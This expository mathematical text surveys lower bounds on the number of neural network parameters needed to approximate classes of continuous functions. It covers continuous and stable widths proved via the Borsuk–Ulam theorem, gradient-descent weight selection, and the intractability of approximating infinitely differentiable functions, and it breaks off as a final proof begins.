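# Lower bounds on the number of neural network parameters needed to approximate arbitrary continuous functions

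## What does it mean for a network to approximate every function in a class?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In approximation theory, the number of parameters a network needs depends heavily on which functions it must approximate. A network can add up a hundred inputs with about a hundred parameters. But if one layout must work for every function in a broad class, such as all functions of d variables whose slope along each axis is at most 1, the known theorems give parameter counts that grow exponentially with d at a fixed permitted error, under assumptions that vary by theorem. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

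### Networks, weights and error

A feedforward network takes d input numbers x₁, …, x_d and sends them through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers z₁, …, z_k that reach it by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function:

y = σ(w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k + b)

The output unit does the same but doesn't apply σ. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous, piecewise linear function of its inputs.

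An architecture, as Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, uses the word, is a network with its weights left unspecified. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, those between the input and the output. (Yarotsky's 2017 paper counts the input and output layers too, so that a network with one hidden layer has depth 3 there.) W is the number of weights and biases together, and from here on "weights" includes the biases. For a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, the formula in DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), *Neural Network Approximation*, gives

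W = (d + 1)H + (L − 1)H(H + 1) + (H + 1)

when each of the L hidden layers has H units. Ten inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units make 21,401 weights. The choice of ReLU matters little among piecewise linear activations: Yarotsky proved that replacing it by any other continuous one with finitely many breakpoints changes W by a constant factor at most.

The target functions are defined on the unit cube [0,1]^d. The uniform error of an approximation g to a target f is the maximum of |f(x) − g(x)| over all x in the cube, and ε denotes the permitted error. This measure is strict, since an approximation that is perfect except in one tiny corner of the cube, where it is off by 1, has uniform error 1.

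### What universal approximation leaves out

The claim that neural networks can approximate any function may mean that some network comes close to a given function, that a single architecture can come close to every function in a class with suitable weights for each one, or that a training algorithm will find those weights.

The universal approximation theorem is the result that each function has some network that approximates it. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for networks with one hidden layer and any continuous activation that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. (ReLU does not have this shape, but the difference of two ReLUs, σ(t) − σ(t − 1), does, so the theorem also holds for ReLU networks with twice as many units.) The proof is by contradiction. If the networks could not come close to some continuous function,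 then by standard results of functional analysis there would be a nonzero signed measure against which every possible hidden unit integrates to zero. Cybenko shows that only the zero measure has that property. The proof does not construct an approximation, so it does not show how many units are needed. Cybenko acknowledged this and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

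Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar theorem by a different method and also did not address how many units are needed. They left the growth of this number with the input dimension for further work. They also concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be poor learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and output. The universal approximation theorem alone is not enough to determine which of these is the cause.

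Polynomials, splines and wavelets are also universal, as DeVore and colleagues point out, so universality does not set networks apart from older methods. Weierstrass proved it for polynomials in one variable in 1885. According to Pinkus (2003), in *Negative Theorems in Approximation Theory*, about twenty-five more years passed before anyone successfully tackled the question of how fast the error falls as the degree rises.

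The claim about a whole class puts the choices in a different order. First someone fixes an architecture. Then an opponent picks any function f from the target class F, and only after that does one choose the weights w. The result is a worst-case error,

the supremum over f in F of the smallest uniform error that any w achieves on f,

and the architecture serves the class at accuracy ε if this number is at most ε. A lower bound on W for this task is a worst-case bound: it concerns the hardest functions in F, and a particular member of F may need far fewer weights.

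The worst-case error above assumes complete knowledge of f, whereas a training algorithm sees a finite number of examples and searches for weights in small steps. DeVore and colleagues treat the two settings separately because knowing the smallest achievable error does not provide a method for achieving it. Lower bounds on W still apply to trained networks that must handle the whole class, because if no choice of weights in an architecture comes within ε of some target, no algorithm can find one. Upper bounds on W do not guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

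### Why the class has to limit variation

The broadest class to try is all continuous functions with values between −1 and 1. No fixed ReLU architecture can approximate every function in this class to a useful accuracy. The target may, for example, depend on x₁ alone and swing M times between +1 and −1 as x₁ runs from 0 to 1. With the other inputs fixed, a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of x₁. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove that this function has at most (2H)^L pieces, whatever the network's weights, where H is the number of units in the widest hidden layer.

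If the network's error is less than 1, its output is positive wherever the target equals +1 and negative wherever the target equals −1. The output must therefore make M alternating rises and falls, each of which needs its own linear piece. This is impossible when M exceeds (2H)^L, so the error is then at least 1. The constant function 0, which needs no hidden units, already achieves error 1 on every function in the class.

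This argument does not apply to some unusual activations. Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proved that a fixed architecture whose units compute sines and arcsines can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, and that fixed architectures with most activations in practical use cannot. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an apparent counterexample for ReLU, a fixed network that Bournez and colleagues constructed in 2025 to approximate arbitrary continuous functions. That network needs an encoding of the target function as part of its input, so its weights do not have to store the function's description.

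For ReLU networks, then, a bound on W makes sense only for a class that limits how fast its members vary. The usual gauge is the modulus of continuity,

ω_f(δ) = the maximum of |f(x) − f(y)| over all x, y in the cube at distance at most δ,

which is the most that f can change over a distance δ. The zigzag target above has ω_f(1/M) = 2, and since M is arbitrary, no single modulus covers all such targets.

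The standard example of a class with limited variation is the Lipschitz class, which consists of all functions on the unit cube with values between −1 and 1 and partial derivatives at most 1 in absolute value. The derivatives need to exist only almost everywhere, so the functions may have kinks. The values of such a function at x and y differ by at most |x₁ − y₁| + … + |x_d − y_d|, so ω_f(δ) ≤ √d·δ. The Lipschitz class is the case r = 1 of the class of smoothness r, which contains the functions whose values and partial derivatives up to order r are all at most 1 in absolute value.

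On these classes, universal approximation implies that a common architecture exists. Every member of the class is within ε/2 of one of finitely many functions. By Cybenko's theorem, each of those functions is within ε/2 of a network with one hidden layer. An architecture with a hidden layer as wide as the widest of these networks can reproduce each of them, so it can approximate every member of the class to within ε. This argument gives no estimate of the width, which requires an explicit construction.

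### An upper bound from interpolation on a grid

In one dimension the construction amounts to joining dots. Divide [0,1] into N equal intervals, read off f at the N + 1 endpoints, called knots, and connect the values by straight lines. The resulting function is

g(x) = b + w₀σ(x) + w₁σ(x − 1/N) + … + w_(N−1)σ(x − (N−1)/N),

where b = f(0), w₀ is the slope on the first interval, and every later coefficient is the change of slope at its knot. That is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of N units. Yarotsky gives the error estimate for the Lipschitz class: any x lies within 1/(2N) of a knot, where f and g agree, and over that distance each of them moves by at most 1/(2N), so they differ by at most 1/N.

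Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, carries this over to d dimensions. The grid now has (N + 1)^d knots, about N^d for fixed d and large N. Cut the cube into small simplexes (triangles when d = 2) with corners at the knots. For each knot n/N, where n is a vector of whole numbers, there is a "spike", a piecewise linear function that equals 1 at this knot and 0 at all the others. The approximation adds up the spikes, each multiplied by the value of f at its knot:

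g(x) = the sum over all knots of f(n/N)·φ(Nx − n)

The spike φ is the positive part of the minimum of d(d + 1) simple expressions such as 1 + x₁ − x₂ or 1 − x₁. ReLU units can compute a minimum because min(a, b) = a − σ(a − b). The number of weights needed for one spike therefore depends on d but not on N, and the total number of weights W in the network is of order N^d.

Inside a simplex, g(x) is a weighted average of the values of f at the corners. Each corner differs from x by at most 1/N in every coordinate, so for f in the Lipschitz class each of those values is within d/N of f(x), and so is their average. For a general continuous function, Yarotsky obtains the bound 3d·ω_f(1/N). Taking N = d/ε, rounded up, guarantees error at most ε on the Lipschitz class and makes W of order ε^(−d) when d is fixed. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, N is 100 and the network needs about 1.1 × 10^20 knots.

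The only weights in this network that depend on the target f are the values f(n/N). If two targets differ by at most δ everywhere, their weights also differ by at most δ, so the rule that assigns weights to targets is continuous in this case.

Smoother targets allow a coarser grid. In Yarotsky's 2017 construction, the network approximates f near each knot by its Taylor polynomial of degree r − 1 and blends neighbouring polynomials together, with an error of at most (2^d d^r / r!)·N^(−r). Polynomials require multiplication, which a piecewise linear function can only imitate. The identity xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²) reduces the task to squaring. Composing a tent-shaped function with itself up to m times and adding the results with suitable coefficients interpolates x² at 2^m + 1 points, with error 2^(−2m−2), for a number of weights proportional to m. Accuracy in multiplication is thus cheap,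 and the total comes to

W of order ε^(−d/r)·ln(1/ε), with depth of order ln(1/ε).

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the exponent of 1/ε is now d/r instead of d. With d = 10 inputs and r = 2, it falls from 10 to 5. At a given d, the constant in front can offset much of this reduction. In this example, the factor 2^d d^r / r! is 51,200.

### The bump family

Most arguments that even a better-designed network cannot manage with far fewer than N^d weights use the same collection of hard-to-approximate functions, which have many small bumps whose heights one can choose freely.

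Divide the cube into N^d smaller cubes, or cells, of side 1/N, and let c be the centre of one of them. Along each axis i put a tent over the cell,

T_i(x) = max(0, 1 − 2N|x_i − c_i|),

which rises from 0 at one wall of the cell to 1 in the middle and falls back to 0 at the other wall, with slope 2N on both sides. The product T₁(x)·T₂(x)·…·T_d(x) is a bump that equals 1 at the centre of the cell and 0 on its boundary and everywhere outside. Multiply it by a height h between −1/(2N) and 1/(2N), do the same in every cell with a height of its own, and add up the results. The bump family consists of all the functions obtained in this way.

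Every such sum of bumps belongs to the Lipschitz class. Only one bump is nonzero inside each cell, and its partial derivative along axis i is h times the slope of T_i times the product of the other tents. This derivative is at most 1/(2N) · 2N · 1 = 1 in absolute value. The bumps vanish at the cell walls, so the sum is continuous for any heights. Changing one height changes the function only in the corresponding cell, so the N^d heights can be chosen independently.

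Now give every bump its full height and choose only the signs, +1/(2N) or −1/(2N). An approximation with uniform error below 1/(2N) must have the correct sign at every cell centre, so one architecture that serves the Lipschitz class at this accuracy must be able to produce all 2^(N^d) patterns of signs. With N = 5 the peaks have height 0.1, and an error below 0.1 leaves this many signs to get right:

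| Inputs d | Independent bumps, 5^d |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 100 | about 7.9 × 10^69 |

For functions of smoothness r, smooth bumps replace the tents. Shrinking a bump's width by a factor of N multiplies its derivatives of order r by N^r, so keeping them bounded limits the bump's height to a constant times N^(−r), as Yarotsky derives. If ε is proportional to N^(−r), the number of independent bumps, N^d, is of order ε^(−d/r), which is the same power of 1/ε as in the upper bound.

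Having N^d free heights does not by itself imply that a network needs N^d weights. DeVore and colleagues describe a method that approximates every function in the class using a single parameter. It picks finitely many functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them, then draws a curve through them in the space of functions. The parameter is the position along the curve, and for any target, some position gives an approximation within ε. To rule out such methods, a lower bound must restrict how the parameters are chosen or used. Some proofs require the weights to vary continuously with the target. Others allow discontinuous changes and use the VC dimension of ReLU architectures, which is the largest number of points at which a thresholded network can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. A third group counts the bits needed to store the weights.

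## Why do weights that vary continuously with the function have to be exponentially many?

The one-parameter method may assign parameters that lie far apart on its curve to two nearly identical targets. In *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989) excluded such methods by requiring the parameters to depend continuously on the target. This requirement alone makes the number of parameters grow exponentially. For the Lipschitz class with d inputs, an error below 0.1 requires at least 5^d parameters.

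### The theorem of 1989

An approximation method with W parameters consists of two maps. The encoder a assigns W real numbers a(f) to each target function f, and the decoder M turns any W numbers into a function on the cube. For a neural network, the encoder is the rule for choosing the weights, and the decoder is the architecture.

Write ‖g‖ for the largest absolute value of a function g on the cube, so that ‖f − g‖ is the uniform error of g as an approximation to f. The theorem states that if a is continuous on the class F of smoothness r, then

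the supremum over f in F of ‖f − M(a(f))‖ ≥ c·W^(−r/d).

The constant c > 0 depends on r and d but not on W or on the method. Solving for W shows that an error of at most ε on the whole class requires W to be at least a constant times ε^(−d/r). Yarotsky applied the bound in this form to ReLU networks in 2017.

Continuity of a means that when a sequence of targets converges to f, the corresponding weights converge to a(f). According to *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks* (2023), the 1989 paper left some doubt about which notion of convergence it used, so the 2023 paper gives its own full proof. That proof works for any norm, so the theorem also covers rules whose weights change little only when the target's derivatives also change little.

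The theorem makes no assumption about the decoder M, which may use any activation and any number of layers and need not be continuous or even a neural network. Adding depth or replacing ReLU therefore cannot lower the bound. The bound also applies to the fixed architecture of sines and arcsines that approximates every continuous function, so its weights must vary discontinuously with the target. Weights that stay the same for all targets count as part of the decoder, so the bound applies to the number of weights that change with the target.

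### The proof

If the bump family has N cells per axis and W is smaller than N^d, then the method has error at least 1/(2N) on some function in the Lipschitz class.

Since the bumps do not overlap and each peaks at 1, the norm of a sum with heights h₁, h₂, … is the largest |h_k|, and every sum with norm at most 1/(2N) belongs to the Lipschitz class. The sums of any W + 1 of the N^d bumps form a linear space of dimension W + 1, and the class contains the whole ball of radius 1/(2N) in that space. The Bernstein width of the class is the largest radius that such a ball can have, over all linear spaces of dimension W + 1, so it is at least 1/(2N).

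The surface of this ball consists of the functions with norm exactly 1/(2N), and the point opposite f is −f. With the heights as coordinates, it is the surface of a cube in W + 1 dimensions, which one can inflate continuously into a round sphere while keeping opposite points opposite.

By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which Karol Borsuk published in 1933, every continuous map from the W-dimensional sphere (the surface of a ball in W + 1 dimensions) to lists of W real numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. When W = 1, the sphere is a circle and the proof is short. For a continuous map a, let D(z) = a(z) − a(−z). D changes continuously from D(z) to −D(z) as the point moves halfway round the circle from z to −z, so it must be zero somewhere on the way. For larger W, the proof requires tools from topology.

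The encoder is a continuous map from this sphere to lists of W numbers. So there is a function f with ‖f‖ = 1/(2N) and a(f) = a(−f). The decoder receives the same numbers for both targets and returns the same function g for both. By the triangle inequality,

‖f − g‖ + ‖−f − g‖ ≥ ‖2f‖ = 1/N,

so at least one of the two errors is 1/(2N) or more, which completes the proof.

The smallest case has one input, two bumps and one parameter. The heights h₁ and h₂ lie between −1/4 and 1/4. If the encoder stores the sum h₁ + h₂, it gives the number 0 to both the target with heights (1/4, −1/4) and its negative. Whatever function the decoder returns for 0 differs from one of these two targets by at least 1/4 at the centre of the first bump. Every continuous encoder gives the same number to some such pair, though which pair depends on the encoder.

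With N = 5 the lower bound on the error is 0.1, so an error below 0.1 on the Lipschitz class requires at least 5^d weights, or about 9.5 × 10^13 for twenty inputs. To get the general rate, let N be the smallest whole number with N^d > W. Then N is at most 2W^(1/d), and the error is at least ¼·W^(−1/d). For smoothness r, the same steps applied to the smooth bumps give the exponent −r/d.

Interpolation on a grid attains this rate for the Lipschitz class, and its weights vary continuously with the function. The power of W in the theorem therefore cannot be improved, although the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor that depends on d. For smoother functions, Yarotsky notes that the weights of his network of local Taylor polynomials also vary continuously with the function. The number of weights it needs exceeds the lower bound by a logarithmic factor in 1/ε.

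### Comparison with linear methods

The theorem belongs to a theory that began with Kolmogorov in 1936. He asked how well the best linear space of dimension n can approximate all functions in a class, and the resulting worst-case error is the Kolmogorov width. Later definitions put other restrictions on the encoder and the decoder. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*, arranges them as follows:

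| Width | Encoder (target to n numbers) | Decoder (n numbers to function) |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | any | linear |
| Gelfand | linear | any |
| Linear | linear | linear |
| Manifold, or continuous nonlinear | continuous | continuous |

The entry for the Gelfand width holds for convex classes that contain −f whenever they contain f, as all the smoothness classes here do. The Bernstein width is a lower bound for all four.

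A continuous nonlinear width became necessary because nonlinear methods had overtaken linear ones. *Nonlinear approximation* (DeVore, 1998) describes methods that use a fine mesh where the target is rough and a coarse mesh where it is smooth. On functions with isolated singularities, these methods achieve rates that no fixed linear space can match. It was unclear whether some other nonlinear method could do better still. The widths showed that, for the usual smoothness classes, no method whose parameters vary continuously with the function improves on the order of error that wavelets reach when only the n largest terms are kept.

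The advantage over linear methods disappears when the class and the error use the same measure of size. This is true of the class of smoothness r with uniform error, because the bounds on the derivatives and on the error both apply at every point. Linear methods already achieve the order n^(−r/d) on this class, so a neural network with continuous weight selection can beat a fixed grid by at most a constant factor. DeVore and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that networks offer nothing new. The results concern classes that mathematicians defined through derivatives long before anyone studied networks, and a network may do much better on other kinds of classes.

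### When the error is an average

Many applications measure the root-mean-square gap between target and approximation instead of the largest gap. The L_p norm of a function f is the p-th root of the integral of |f|^p, which gives the root mean square when p = 2 and the maximum in the limit p = ∞. One can also bound the derivatives in an L_q norm instead of at every point. By 1993, DeVore and several co-authors had shown that W parameters suffice for an error of order W^(−r/d) whenever the class is compact in the L_p norm. The lower bound from the 1989 paper matched this only when q ≤ p or p ≤ q ≤ 2, which excludes the Lipschitz class with root-mean-square error (q = ∞, p = 2).

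The old method of proof loses the exponent d in the root-mean-square norm because the Bernstein width is too small. A linear space of bump sums always contains functions concentrated on a few bumps. To be as large in this norm as the other functions, they would need very tall bumps, which would break the slope limit. The class therefore contains only small balls. By the formula that Siegel quotes, the Bernstein width of the Lipschitz class in this norm is of order W^(−1/d − 1/2). Setting this equal to ε and solving for W gives a lower bound of order ε^(−2d/(d+2)), in which the exponent of 1/ε never exceeds 2 for any number of inputs.

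Siegel recovered it with a curved sphere. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem requires a continuous family in which the point opposite each f is its negative, but the family does not have to lie in a linear space. Siegel starts with M bumps, where M is at least 2W, and chooses a (W + 1)-dimensional subspace of the space of their heights in which every nonzero vector has at most W zero entries. A random subspace has this property with probability 1.

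On the unit sphere of this space, every vector has at least M − W entries that are larger in absolute value than some fixed τ > 0. Dividing all entries by τ and cutting them off at −1 and 1 is a continuous operation that turns opposite vectors into opposite vectors. Afterwards, at least half of the entries are exactly 1 or −1. We multiply these entries by the greatest permitted height and use them as the bump heights of a function. At least half of its bumps then have full height, so none of these functions is small on average. The rest of the proof is the same as before and gives an error of at least a constant times W^(−r/d) for all p and q between 1 and ∞ for which the class is compact. For the Lipschitz class with root-mean-square error, the number of weights is again at least of order ε^(−d) when d is fixed.

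(The statement about M bumps with heights between −1 and 1 was older. Siegel credits it to a 1989 paper by Khodulev and gives a new proof.)

### Is continuity a reasonable requirement?

One objection is that the best possible weights do not vary continuously. In *Geometry and topology of continuous best and near best approximations*, Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt proved a general result about choosing approximations from any set S of functions, such as all functions that a given architecture can produce. If a continuous rule picks a best approximation from S for every target, then every target has exactly one best approximation in S. The result requires a strictly convex norm, in which the midpoint of two different functions of norm 1 always has norm less than 1. This holds for the root-mean-square norm but not for the uniform norm.

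To prove this, let m be a best approximation from S to a target x, and let y be any point strictly between m and x on the line joining them. The ball around y with m on its surface lies inside the ball around x with m on its surface, and by strict convexity the two surfaces meet only at m. No element of S lies inside the larger ball, so m is the only best approximation to y. The rule must therefore assign m to every such y and, by continuity, to x as well. If x had a second best approximation m′, the same argument would force the rule to assign m′ to x, which is a contradiction.

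A target function can easily have more than one best approximation by a neural network. Suppose the target has two equal, narrow peaks, one at 1/4 and one at 3/4, and the network has enough units to reproduce one of them but not both. By symmetry, reproducing either peak gives the same root-mean-square error. If one peak becomes slightly higher, the best network reproduces that one, so a small change in the target moves the output from one peak to the other. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt published an earlier version of their theorem in 1999 in *Approximation by neural networks is not continuous*.

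Accepting a slightly worse approximation does not always restore continuity. Kainen and colleagues also proved that best approximations are unique if, for every δ > 0, some continuous rule comes within δ of the best error on every target, provided S is closed and its bounded subsets have compact closure. In norms that are not strictly convex, such as the uniform norm, these rules can exist without uniqueness. The best approximations to each target must then form a connected set, so there cannot be exactly two.

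These results concern each target separately, whereas the 1989 theorem concerns the worst error over a class. A continuous rule can be far from optimal on the two-peak target and still have a worst-case error of the best order, as interpolation on a grid does for the Lipschitz class. *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) shows that dropping continuity reduces the worst-case uniform error by at least a factor logarithmic in the size of the network. *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (2019) finds that deep ReLU networks can achieve a logarithmic improvement, but not with continuous selection.

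The main argument for continuity is numerical stability. Measurements of a target contain errors, and DeVore points out that with a continuous encoder, a slight disturbance of the target changes the parameters only slightly. This is a weak form of stability because continuity sets no numerical limit on how much the parameters can change for a given change in the target. A change of 10^(−50) in the target may still change the weights by 1. DeVore and colleagues report the criticism that continuity is therefore too weak to match what numerical analysts mean by stability.

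Requiring only continuity makes the lower bound stronger, since a bound for all continuous methods also holds for all stable ones. But it also allows absurd methods on classes that contain no spheres. Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, using a sequence of mutually orthogonal elements f₁, f₂, … of a Hilbert space whose sizes α₁ > α₂ > … tend slowly to zero. The encoder sends f_j to the number α_j for j up to some limit k, and sends all later elements to α_k. The decoder joins f_k, …, f₁ by straight lines. Both maps are continuous, and the error is less than √2·α_k, which tends to zero as k grows, so a single parameter is enough for any accuracy.

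The drawback is that the decoder is sensitive to small changes in the parameter. For α_j = 1/(1 + log₂ j) and k = 1024, the last two parameter values differ by about 0.000012, while the two elements they encode are about 0.13 apart. The decoder thus stretches the distance by a factor of about 11,000, and this factor grows without limit as k increases.

### Stable widths

To exclude such methods, Cohen and colleagues fix a number γ ≥ 1 and require that neither map stretches any distance by more than γ:

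‖a(f) − a(g)‖ ≤ γ·‖f − g‖ and ‖M(x) − M(y)‖ ≤ γ·‖x − y‖.

One may choose the norm on the parameters freely. The smallest worst-case error of such methods with W parameters is the stable manifold width.

Stability limits how much information each parameter can carry, as a packing argument shows. Suppose we pick as many targets as possible from a ball of radius δ, all at least δ/2 apart, and a stable method with m parameters approximates each to within δ/8. The approximations are then at least δ/4 apart. Since the decoder stretches distances by at most γ, the parameter vectors are at least δ/(4γ) apart. The encoder also stretches distances by at most γ, so these vectors all lie in an m-dimensional ball of radius γδ, which has room for at most (1 + 16γ²)^m of them. With γ = 2 this is 65^m, or about 6 bits per parameter each time the accuracy doubles.

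Summing over successive doublings links the stable widths to metric entropy, the number of bits needed to specify an approximation within ε of any function in a class. If the stable widths decrease like W^(−s) for some s ≥ 1, the error achievable with n bits must decrease at least as fast as n^(−s), and a similar argument covers smaller s. For functions with r bounded derivatives, the error with n bits is of order n^(−r/d). Cohen and colleagues conclude that stable methods with W parameters have an error of at least a constant times W^(−r/d). This is the same rate as in the 1989 theorem, but the proof counts functions instead of using topology.

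In a Hilbert space, for example with root-mean-square error, a converse holds for every compact class. If n bits achieve error ε, a method with 26n parameters and γ = 2 achieves error 3ε, so requiring stability does not change the rate for smoothness classes in that norm. Cohen and colleagues left the general question open for other norms in 2020, but the grid method resolves it for the Lipschitz class with uniform error. Neither reading off the values at the knots nor interpolating between those values increases the largest difference between two functions, so the grid method is stable with γ = 1, and it attains the rate W^(−1/d).

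A further result in the same paper bears directly on the objection to continuity, because it allows the encoder to jump. It requires only that the size of the weight vector is at most γ times the size of the target, and that the output changes by at most

γ·‖x − y‖^β + E

when the weights change from x to y. Here β is a fixed positive number and E is the worst-case error of the method. Under these conditions the comparison with metric entropy still holds up to a logarithmic factor. A method that beats the rate W^(−r/d) by more than such a factor must therefore use either weights that grow without limit as W increases or a decoder that becomes ever more sensitive to them. Jumps in the weights are not enough by themselves.

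### Gradient descent as a weight selection

A training procedure is also a rule that assigns weights to targets, and under some conditions it is continuous. Let g(x, w) be the output of the network at input x with weights w, and let ∇g be the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the weights. Fix the sample points x₁, …, x_n, the step size η, the number of steps T and the random seed, which determines the initial weights w₀. Gradient descent on the squared error computes

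w_(t+1) = w_t + (η/n)·(the sum over i of (f(x_i) − g(x_i, w_t))·∇g(x_i, w_t)).

If the activation is smooth, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the right-hand side is continuous in both w_t and the values f(x_i). Training starts from the same w₀ for every target, so w₁ depends continuously on f, and by induction so does w_T. The 1989 theorem therefore applies to this procedure. If the network has fewer than 5^d weights, its uniform error after training is at least 0.1 for some function in the Lipschitz class, regardless of the number of samples and steps. The argument also holds with momentum, small batches and a schedule of step sizes, provided that the seed and the schedule are fixed in advance. The function with this error may differ from one seed to another.

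Continuity here does not imply stability in the sense of Cohen and colleagues. If one training step can increase the distance between two weight vectors by a factor of 1.01, then 10,000 steps can increase it by a factor of up to 10^43. The bounds for a fixed γ may therefore not be useful for a long training run, but the bound from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem still applies.

With ReLU, the argument fails at the second step. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so ∇g(x_i, w) jumps when a unit switches on at one of the sample points. Two almost equal targets can produce weights w₁ on different sides of such a jump, and these weights can then move apart abruptly.

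The proof can be extended to cover practitioners who choose among several runs based on the results, such as by keeping the best one. In this extension, a rule picks one of m runs, each with smooth activations and its own seed. Each target function has a list containing the weights from all m runs and the target's distances from m − 1 sets, where the i-th set consists of the targets for which the rule picks run i. The list has m(W + 1) − 1 numbers, all continuous in the target. If m(W + 1) ≤ N^d, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem guarantees that some target f has the same list as −f.

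Both functions then lie in, or at the edge of, a single run's set, and that run assigns them the same weights, so the worst-case error is again at least 1/(2N). Choosing among m runs can therefore lower the bound on W by at most a factor of about m. Early stopping chooses among the weights after each of T steps, so it can lower the bound by at most a factor of about T. With twenty inputs and a million steps to choose from, an error below 0.1 still requires about 95 million weights.

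Training until convergence needs another argument, because a limit of continuous maps may be discontinuous. In *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*, Yarotsky (2024) studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for models whose output has a Lipschitz continuous derivative with respect to the weights. He proved that if a set of targets is a continuous copy of the W-dimensional sphere, without self-intersections, gradient flow with W parameters fails to learn at least one of them, even in unlimited time. The sphere in the bump family is such a set whenever W < N^d.

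At each moment the weights depend continuously on the target, so two opposite targets on the sphere have the same weights, and at least one of them has a loss above a fixed positive level. This pair may change over time. But the loss for each target never increases, so if it tended to zero for every target on the sphere, it would do so uniformly by compactness. Every loss would then eventually fall below the fixed level, which is a contradiction.

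A model can fail on some targets and still succeed on nearly all of them. Yarotsky also proved that for any probability distribution over targets described by finitely many numbers, there is a model with two parameters that gradient flow trains successfully with probability as close to 1 as desired. He built the model for this purpose by an infinite hierarchical procedure, and no single elementary function expresses it. One parameter is not enough, because gradient flow can then move in only one direction along a curve and stops at the first obstacle.

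## Does unlimited smoothness remove the exponential cost?

Unlimited smoothness does not always remove the exponential dependence on the dimension d. When a network's weights vary continuously with the target, a class of smoothness r requires a number of weights of order ε^(−d/r). This is only 1/ε when r = d, and the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero if derivatives of every order are bounded. However, the constant in front of the power of ε can still grow exponentially with d, as Novak and Woźniakowski (2009) showed for one class of functions in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable*.

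Their class, F_d, consists of all infinitely differentiable functions on the unit cube whose values and partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in absolute value. It includes sin(x₁) and the product x₁x₂…x_d, but not sin(2x₁), whose slope reaches 2. F_d is extremely small. Krieg and Ullrich (2026) point out in *Approximation of Functions* that it contains only analytic functions, which are functions that equal their Taylor series near each point.

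Novak and Woźniakowski proved that with fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements of the target (⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down), the smallest possible worst-case uniform error on F_d is exactly 1. The constant function 0 achieves this error without any measurements. With 100 inputs, 10^15 measurements therefore do not reduce the worst-case error.

### Measurements and decoding

A measurement here is a continuous linear functional L, which assigns a number to each function and satisfies L(af + bg) = aL(f) + bL(g). Examples are the value of f at a point, a derivative of f at a point, and the average of f over a region. An algorithm takes a first measurement L₁(f), may choose L₂ based on the result, and continues this way up to L_n. An arbitrary decoder then turns the n numbers into a function on the cube.

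Let e(n, d) be the smallest worst-case error of such algorithms on F_d, and let n(ε, d) be the smallest number of measurements that brings this error down to ε. Because n(ε, d) counts only measurements, a lower bound on it holds however much computing power the decoder uses.

### Rate of convergence and cost at a fixed error

For any fixed d and any r, however large, there is a constant C with

e(n, d) ≤ C·n^(−r) for all n ≥ 1.

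The rate of convergence is the exponent, which is infinite for F_d. But C depends on d and r. By the theorem, the error is still 1 at n = 2^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, so C is at least (2^⌊d/2⌋ − 1)^r. For twenty inputs, this bound is about a million when r = 2 and about 10^30 when r = 10. A larger r therefore requires a larger C, and the error starts to fall quickly only after a number of measurements exponential in d.

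*A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules* (2026) notes that a slow rate such as n^(−α/d) does not by itself imply the curse of dimensionality. For example, the functions on the unit cube that change by at most 1/d per unit of distance have rate n^(−1/d), which is very slow for large d. Yet the value at the centre alone determines the whole function to within 1/(2√d), because every point of the cube lies within √d/2 of the centre.

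The theory of tractability therefore tracks ε and d together. A problem is polynomially tractable if n(ε, d) ≤ C·ε^(−p)·d^q for some constants C, p and q, and strongly polynomially tractable if this holds with q = 0, so that the bound does not involve d. Weak tractability requires only that

ln n(ε, d) / (1/ε + d) tends to 0 as 1/ε + d tends to infinity.

This rules out exponential growth in d but allows, for example, a cost of 2^√d.

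Huang and Zhang proved in 2007 that for any fixed n, e(n, d) tends to 1 as d grows, so the problem is not strongly polynomially tractable. They conjectured that it is not polynomially tractable either. The 2009 theorem proves their conjecture and shows that even weak tractability fails. Weak tractability would require the ratio in its definition to tend to 0, but for ε = 1/2 the ratio is at least ⌊d/2⌋·ln 2/(2 + d), which tends to about 0.35. In an earlier paper, *Multivariate Approximation of Smooth Functions* (2008), Novak and Woźniakowski had found an infinite convergence rate together with exponential dependence on d when the error also includes derivatives, but they left the case of uniform error open.

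### The proof

The bump family cannot be used here, because an analytic function that is zero outside one cell is zero everywhere. Novak and Woźniakowski instead used polynomials that extend over the whole cube and are linear in each variable.

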